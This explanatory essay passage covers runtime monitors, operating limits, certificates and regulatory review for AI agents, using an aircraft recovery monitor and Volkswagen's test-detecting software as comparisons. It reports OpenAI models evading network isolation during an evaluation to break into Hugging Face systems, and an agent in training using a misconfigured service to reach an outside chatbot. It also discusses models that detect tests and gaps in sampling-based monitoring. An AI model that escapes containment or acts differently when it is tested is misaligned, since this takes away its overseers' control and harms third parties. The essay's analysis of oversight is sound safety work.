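*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching condition. If x is the aircraft's present state, including its height and speed, the monitor predicts the state φ(x) that the complex controller's next command would lead to. It then applies this rule:

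- if φ(x) is in the safe set C, carry out the command;
- otherwise, use the backup.

The set C must contain only states from which the backup can still recover. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second. The backup takes one second to roll the aircraft upright, during which it falls 100 metres. The backup then slows the descent by 20 metres a second every second, so the aircraft falls another 100²/(2 × 20) = 250 metres before it levels out. Recovery therefore takes 350 metres, and an aircraft at 300 metres is outside C even though it is undamaged and still flying.

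The monitor also has to account for how far the aircraft will fall before the next check. If it checks ten times a second, the aircraft falls 10 metres between checks. At 355 metres the aircraft can still recover, but by the next check it will be at 345 metres, which is too low. The monitor therefore has to switch at 355 metres, and in practice earlier, to allow for measurement errors.

Switching much too early is also a problem, because some pilots fly low on purpose and a monitor that took over at 1,000 metres would make that impossible. The exact boundary of the recoverable region can be hard to calculate, however. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that engineers can use a fixed, simpler region instead. A computer can check this region quickly, but the monitor then intervenes in some situations where the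 backup could have taken over later and still recovered. Another method is to calculate escape routes during the flight and keep the most recent safe one ready.

With this design, engineers can replace the complex controller, even with an AI model, without verifying the new one. They need to review the monitor if the aircraft changes. For example, if a heavy load limits the backup to slowing the descent by 15 metres per second each second, the backup needs about 433 metres instead of 350, and the old switching condition would then allow a crash.

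All of this assumes that a safe state exists, that the backup can reach it, and that the monitor can predict the next state well enough to switch in time. Aircraft designers can use physics to help make that prediction.

### Vehicle emissions: testing cars on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their laboratory tests in the United States because their software detected when a test was under way. It turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and reduced their effectiveness in normal driving, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

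Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure. In a laboratory, for example, a car drives on rollers, so nobody needs to steer. More tests of the same kind would have found nothing wrong, because the software would have detected them too.

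In 2014 a team from West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, first raised doubts when it measured high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use. The EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

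The EPA then told manufacturers it was adding evaluations designed to find such software, as reported in Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. In September 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests for new car models. In these tests, a portable instrument measures the exhaust while the car drives in ordinary traffic. Because road conditions vary and portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, the EU at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

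Since September 2020, EU countries have also had to check vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. A country that registers a million vehicles a year has to make only 25 checks, and not all of these measure emissions. Even a few checks can be informative, though, because cars of the same model normally run the same software, so testing one car can reveal a problem with the whole model.

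Road tests work as long as someone independent can observe the product in ordinary use and the product can't detect that it is being observed. The American researchers could measure a car on a public road without Volkswagen's help.

### Which assumptions an open-ended agent breaks

The refund agent has one job, a few tools and a spending limit. Other agents are much more open-ended, such as a personal assistant that can read its user's email, browse the web, write programs and make purchases. The four assumptions don't apply equally well to both agents.

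| Assumption | Refund agent | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can list changes in advance | Yes for its own updates, no for customers' messages | Only for a small part of what changes |
| Somebody can recognise a modification | Only if the company controls or checks the model and tools | Often not, because a new request can change its purpose |
| A safe state is within reach | Usually, by passing the case to an employee | Only for some tasks |
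| Independent people can sample its use | Yes, from the company's records | Partly, at a cost to privacy |

The card company could write a change control plan for the refund agent. For example, the company might promise to replace the model only if the new one handles at least 98% of 2,000 past cases correctly and never refunds more than the customer paid. Past refunds have a right answer that employees can agree on, much as heart recordings do. The personal assistant has no comparable set of test cases, because its user might ask it to plan a funeral one day and repair a spreadsheet the next. If it writes a program to repair the spreadsheet, that program is new software that no plan could have listed individually. The developer could only set boundaries for such programs, as the FDA suggests for devices that update themselves automatically.

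A request can also change what an agent is for. If a small business owner asks the assistant to rank 40 job applicants, it may change from a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system under the AI Act, even though its model, instructions and tools have not changed. Article 25 can then make the business responsible as the provider. But the business may not realise this, and the assistant's developer would have to notice one request among millions to find out.

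Runtime assurance works reasonably well for the refund agent. The company can delay a refund it hasn't sent, so the backup can be as simple as holding the payment and calling an employee. A delay can harm a customer who needs the money, but the company normally has days to decide rather than seconds.

The assistant may have no safe state to return to. Suppose it is arranging a move and has ended the old lease but not signed the new one. Stopping could leave its user without a home, but continuing could commit them to an expensive flat. A monitor should have intervened before the assistant ended the old lease, even though ending a lease is an ordinary action. Self-driving cars have a similar problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether a command leaves the car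 able to complete its trip within its remaining budget.

The effects of an agent's actions are also harder to predict. A monitor can calculate how far an aircraft will fall in a tenth of a second, but no equation gives the consequences of sending an angry email to a landlord. For some actions, the monitor can use a simpler check, which is whether somebody could undo them. It could let an agent delete a database only if a working copy exists elsewhere. This wouldn't help with the email, which can't be undone once the landlord has read it.

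Independent sampling carries over best. An auditor could draw 300 refunds at random from the card company's records and check each one. The agent can't change its behaviour for this test because it has already done the work. Researchers can also sign up for a personal assistant and test it themselves, as the West Virginia team did with cars. But the assistant's behaviour depends on the user's messages, files and saved notes, so a test of one account is weaker evidence about other accounts than a test of one Volkswagen was about other cars of the same model. An AI model might also recognise the researchers' account as a test, even if no programmer intended it to.

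Sampling real users' accounts would avoid that problem, but the auditor would have to read their private messages. Random sampling is also poor at finding rare disasters. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a sample of 300 tasks will miss it 97% of the time.

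## What could a certificate for an AI agent promise?

The company behind the greeting-card app wants to assure its customers, and perhaps its bank, that its refund agent is safe to use. It could ask an outside reviewer for a certificate, a statement that a named product met stated requirements under stated conditions. The certificate's usefulness depends on which of three promises the reviewer makes.

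Customers would most like a promise that the agent will act well, meaning it pays the right refunds, refuses the wrong ones and does no other harm. To support this, the reviewer would need to know what customers will write in January and how the model will respond, which even thousands of clean tests can't show. The promise can also become false even if the company changes nothing, for example if fraudsters discover a story that the agent tends to accept, and the reviewer would have no way of knowing this had happened.

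A more modest promise is that a particular configuration passed particular tests. The evidence is a record of the versions, the test cases, the number of repeats and the state of the company's accounts after each run. The promise stays true after the configuration changes, but it is then of little use. A rented model could change soon after the tests. At the average rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, 0.86 changes a year, about 19% of hosted models would change within 90 days.

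The reviewer could also promise that operating limits hold whatever the agent chooses. Operating limits are restrictions on an agent's access, spending or actions that something outside the model enforces. To certify that no refund will exceed $200, the reviewer must examine the ordinary program that makes the payments and confirm that the agent has no other way to send money. The certificate then covers messages nobody has written yet, just as the animation format with four commands was safe for animations nobody had drawn. The certificate lapses if someone raises the limit, gives the agent a tool that issues gift vouchers, or leaves the payment system's password where the agent can read it.

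Developers of the strongest models rely on such limits too. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises a document in which OpenAI says it isolates models during research because it doesn't think it can yet prevent harm through alignment alone (training a model to behave as its developers intend).

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models used an internal service for fetching software packages to get past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Someone who read a list of OpenAI's controls might have certified that the models couldn't reach the internet. A reviewer should therefore have a capable agent try to get around the limits, as OpenAI now does with its own strongest models.

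### A certificate for the refund agent

Suppose the reviewer examines the agent on 1 November and issues a certificate on these terms:

- It covers one dated version of the model, the exact standing instructions, and one version each of the tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails.
- The payment system refunds at most $200 per order and $5,000 in any 24 hours.
- The payment system records every refund in a log that the agent can't edit or delete.
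- The reviewer and a manager at the card company can each suspend the agent.
- The certificate expires after 90 days, or as soon as any part it names changes.

The agent's instructions still require it to pass refunds above $50 to an employee. The model may misread that instruction, or a customer may persuade it to make an exception, but neither affects the $200 limit.

If the limits hold and the company stops any fault within two days of the first wrong refund, it can lose at most $10,000 in refunds, which is $5,000 a day for two days. The calculation is the same whether the agent misread a date, a customer tricked it, or the provider changed the model without notice. This kind of promise is attractive because the reviewer doesn't have to foresee the fault.

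The figure depends on details that a customer would probably never notice. If the daily limit resets at midnight, a fault that lasts from late Monday to late Wednesday can use up three daily limits in 48 hours.

| What goes wrong | Most the company can lose in refunds |
|---|---|
| One order | $200 |
| A fault that the company stops within 48 hours, with a limit for any 24 hours | $10,000 |
| The same fault, with a limit that resets at midnight | $15,000 |
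| A fault that nobody notices in 90 days | $450,000 |

The last row is the only limit on a longer fault that doesn't depend on somebody noticing the fault. This is a good reason to give the certificate an expiry date, provided the payment system refuses the agent's requests on day 91.

Stopping a fault also takes time after it has been found. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the company's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the card company finds a fault after 48 hours and needs another two and a half hours to stop it, the agent could already have started on a third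 $5,000.

The limit also has to count the right thing. If the maker of the refund tool changes the amount field from cents to dollars, but the program that enforces the limit still reads cents, a daily limit of $5,000 would allow $500,000 in refunds. The limit therefore has to apply to the money leaving the account. It also has to apply to all copies of the agent together. If the company runs three copies at Christmas and each counts only its own refunds, they can pay out $15,000 a day.

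The company's chance of finding a fault within two days depends on how many refunds the fault affects. Suppose an employee checks 25 randomly chosen refunds each day and always recognises a wrong one. If the fault affects 5% of refunds, the chance of finding it in time is 92%. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 39%, so the company will usually take longer than the two days assumed.

A fault rare enough to take days to find also loses the company little money. If 1% of the $5,000 goes to the wrong people, the company loses $50 a day. The employee takes four and a half days on average to find the fault, by which time the company has lost about $225. The dangerous faults are the ones the employee can't recognise. If a customer has forged a delivery record, the refund looks correct to both the agent and the employee, and the company may keep paying such claims until the certificate expires.

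### What the $10,000 leaves out

Many of the agent's possible mistakes don't involve refunds. It might answer a question about a late parcel with another customer's name and address. If it did this in every conversation and handled 500 a day, it could expose 1,000 customers' details in two days. A spending limit would not prevent this. The company would need a separate limit on access, such as an order tool that returns only the logged-in customer's orders.

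Wrongly refused refunds are harder to limit. The certificate as written protects the company much better than it protects customers, because an agent that refuses every refund still complies with both caps. If the company owes 150 customers $30 each on an average day, two days of refusals would cost customers $9,000, almost as much as the company could lose from two days of wrong payments.

The cap can even cause refusals. In early January, legitimate claims might total $8,000 a day, and the $3,000 above the cap would have to wait. A fraudster who takes $5,000 early in the morning delays every honest customer for the rest of the day. Raising the cap for the season would solve this but double or triple the possible loss.

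A monitor cannot prevent a wrong refusal by stopping the agent, for the reason Schneider gave about cards that never arrive. The company can promise that an employee will read every refusal within three days. The reviewer can check this promise against the log because it has a deadline. But if the agent refuses 100 requests a day and each takes three minutes to read, the employee spends five hours a day on them, which may be a large part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

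### The duties that follow

The certificate's terms describe the agent on 1 November. Someone has to do further work to keep them true until 30 January.

| Duty | Who pays | Who sees the data | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The model's provider and the tools' makers | The card company and the reviewer, who see version records | The provider changes the model under the same name |
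| Retesting | The card company | The reviewer, who sees past cases, preferably without names | The agent passes old cases and fails new ones |
| Sampling of real use | The card company | An employee or auditor, who reads customers' messages | The sample misses rare faults, or the checker is fooled |
| Incident reports | The card company and the provider, which investigate | The reviewer, the affected customers and perhaps a regulator | The company stays silent or never notices |
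| Suspension | The card company in wages, and customers in delays | The people who hold the switch, who see the alerts | Nobody wants to use it |
| Liability | The company a contract or court holds responsible, or its insurer | Lawyers, insurers and the court | Nobody can prove the cause |

A promise to give notice of changes depends on companies that haven't signed the certificate. The card company is probably too small to make a model provider promise anything beyond its standard terms. It can instead run a few hundred fixed test cases every night and treat a sudden change in the results as notice. This costs money and will sometimes raise a false alarm, but it doesn't rely on the provider to report changes.

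If the company always retests the agent on the same cases, its staff will adjust the instructions until the agent passes them, as a manufacturer could with a fixed set of heart recordings. The reviewer should keep some cases secret and add recent ones from the log.

The card company chooses and pays the reviewer, who may want to be hired again in January. A strict reviewer could lose the contract to a lenient one. The headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, show that the company expects similar difficulties with its own outside assessors. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring.

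How much those assessors can see is in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Restricted access limits what an assessor can certify. A reviewer who sees only the refunds the card company selects can vouch for those, but can't estimate how many of the others were wrong.

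Liability can discourage incident reporting. If every reported leak leads to a lawsuit, the card company has a reason not to look for leaks. The reviewer can reduce this temptation by holding a copy of the log, so the company knows that someone else might find the leak first. The contract can also set a much larger penalty for concealing an incident than for the incident itself. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's policy is to investigate failures of its safeguards even if no harm resulted, and to disclose them where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. This procedure is sensible, but the company still makes the final decision about disclosing its own failures.

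Liability covers some of the harm that the caps leave out, because it gives the company a reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. Suppose a leak would cost customers $100,000, and restricting the order tool costs the company $10,000. If the company would have to compensate customers in full, the restriction saves it money if it cuts the chance of a leak by more than 10 percentage points. If customers can trace only half of leaks to the company, the restriction has to cut the chance by more than 20 points to save it money. A log that shows which tool returned which address therefore strengthens the company's incentive by making leaks easier to trace, and it also helps the company find the fault.

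Suspending the agent may be the hardest duty to carry out, though it looks the simplest. On 27 December the manager has 600 unanswered messages and an alert that could be a false alarm. Switching off the agent means calling employees back from holiday, and leaving it on might do no harm. The reviewer can suspend the agent without worrying about the backlog, but may hesitate to anger a client. An automatic rule helps with both problems. For example, it could suspend the agent after three confirmed wrong refunds in a day and let the manager decide when to restart it.

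### Reviews of models

The refund certificate covers one agent at one company, while the main American schemes of late 2026 deal with the strongest general-purpose models and the companies that develop them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which 日本時事新聞 summarises, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. Before moving to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI first tests its alignment, partly by replaying records of past programming work to see how the model would have behaved.

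Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, has outsiders test them too. It also re-examines the alerts from its monitors while staff were using the model. This is a considerable advantage over a single review, because the alerts come from several months of real use, which a test may not resemble. However, employees seldom make some of the requests that customers do, such as asking for refunds.

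In September OpenAI proposed a still earlier check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity.

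OpenAI mostly carries out these reviews itself, under the supervision of a board committee. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds an external auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that a company training and deploying frontier models should have: internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor who also assesses them, and a committee of independent board members who receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

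The accord is voluntary and originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. The standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may have to assess controls that have no agreed minimum.

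*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

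The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or the public use them. It comes from the three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, who released a legislative outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028, by which time OpenAI could have replaced its current models several times.

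| Scheme | What it applies to | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviews | OpenAI's models and safeguards, with monitoring after release | OpenAI, plus outside testers for the most capable models | Company policy |
| White House accord | Six companies' controls on frontier models | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | Voluntary |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models before release | Independent organisations | Bill |
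| FRONTIER Act | Advanced models | Independent organisations | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models before staff or public use, and harm to third parties | Government evaluators | Discussion draft |
| Refund certificate | One agent in use | A reviewer the card company hires | Imaginary contract |

A model could pass every review in the first five rows and still make a bad refund agent, because nobody would have tested the card company's instructions, tools or records. The risks are different too. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework estimates the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and from loss of control, and it rightly leaves out refunds to the wrong customer.

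Some parts of these schemes do apply to agents in use. OpenAI's monitoring after release can connect suspicious activity across many accounts, which the card company could not do, and OpenAI uses what it learns in later risk assessments. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule applies to what a model does, however well it did in tests. If the refund agent sent customers' addresses to a stranger, those customers might be third parties with a claim against the model's developer. The card company might not count as a third party, since it is the developer's own customer, and their contract would probably still govern the money it lost on refunds.

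### Approval first or supervision afterwards?

People who favour approval in advance can point to harm that nobody can undo. If an agent sends 10,000 customers' addresses to a stranger, shutting it down in 35 seconds at best protects customers whose addresses it has not yet sent. A general model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage before anyone investigates. Supervisors often learn about a fault from the harm it causes, and some kinds of harm are unacceptable even once.

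Testing before release finds only the faults that show up in tests, as those of GPT-6.1 Astra did. If a fault appears only when a particular message arrives in January, approval won't prevent it, and an operating limit would protect customers better. For example, an agent that can't open the full address list can't send it to anybody. But that limit has to be in place before the agent starts work, and somebody should check that it is. Accepting this reply means giving up on predicting the agent's choices, but there is still a strong case for inspecting its limits in advance.

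Approval also matters more for models that nobody can recall. OpenAI can halt its models quickly because they run on computers it controls. If a developer lets anyone download a model, thousands of people may have copies within a day, and no regulator can suspend them all. The decision to release is then the last one that affects every copy. Users can also retrain a downloaded model, which makes a review of the original less informative. I think reviewers should therefore try retraining the model themselves before release, rather than skip the review.

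A reviewer has the most bargaining power before the sale, when a developer will fix a fault to get permission. A year later, thousands of businesses may depend on the model, and suspending it would hurt them as well as the developer. Apple's decision to warn privately about Grok instead of removing it immediately fits this pattern. The pressure on the developer ends with approval, but an expiry date restores some of it. The card company, for example, has to satisfy its reviewer again every 90 days.

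The best argument for continuing supervision is that it deals with what happens, including things no approval process would have covered. The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a law requiring approval before release would not have applied to it. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before staff use a model, but even those might have come too late, because this model was still in a research evaluation.

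Supervision didn't prevent the break-in either. The software service the agents were misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. In September, its monitors caught a different agent within 15 minutes. The comparison is rough because the two incidents were not equally serious, but it suggests that a company can get much better at supervision in a couple of months if it has a strong reason to.

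Supervision can also weaken over time. After a year without a wrong refund, the card company may decide that checking 25 a day wastes money and check only five. A fault that affects 5% of refunds would then have a 40% chance of being found within two days, down from 92%, and the $10,000 bound would rest on an assumption that is false more often than true. Unlike approval in advance, which is a single expense with a clear deadline, supervision has a cost that somebody has to justify every month, usually when nothing has gone wrong.

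How much review an agent needs before release should therefore depend on the worst it can do before somebody stops it. The card company could reasonably let its agent issue refunds after modest testing, since two bad days would cost $10,000 and the company may recover some of the money. It would need much stronger evidence before giving the same agent access to every customer's address, and would do better to withhold that access.
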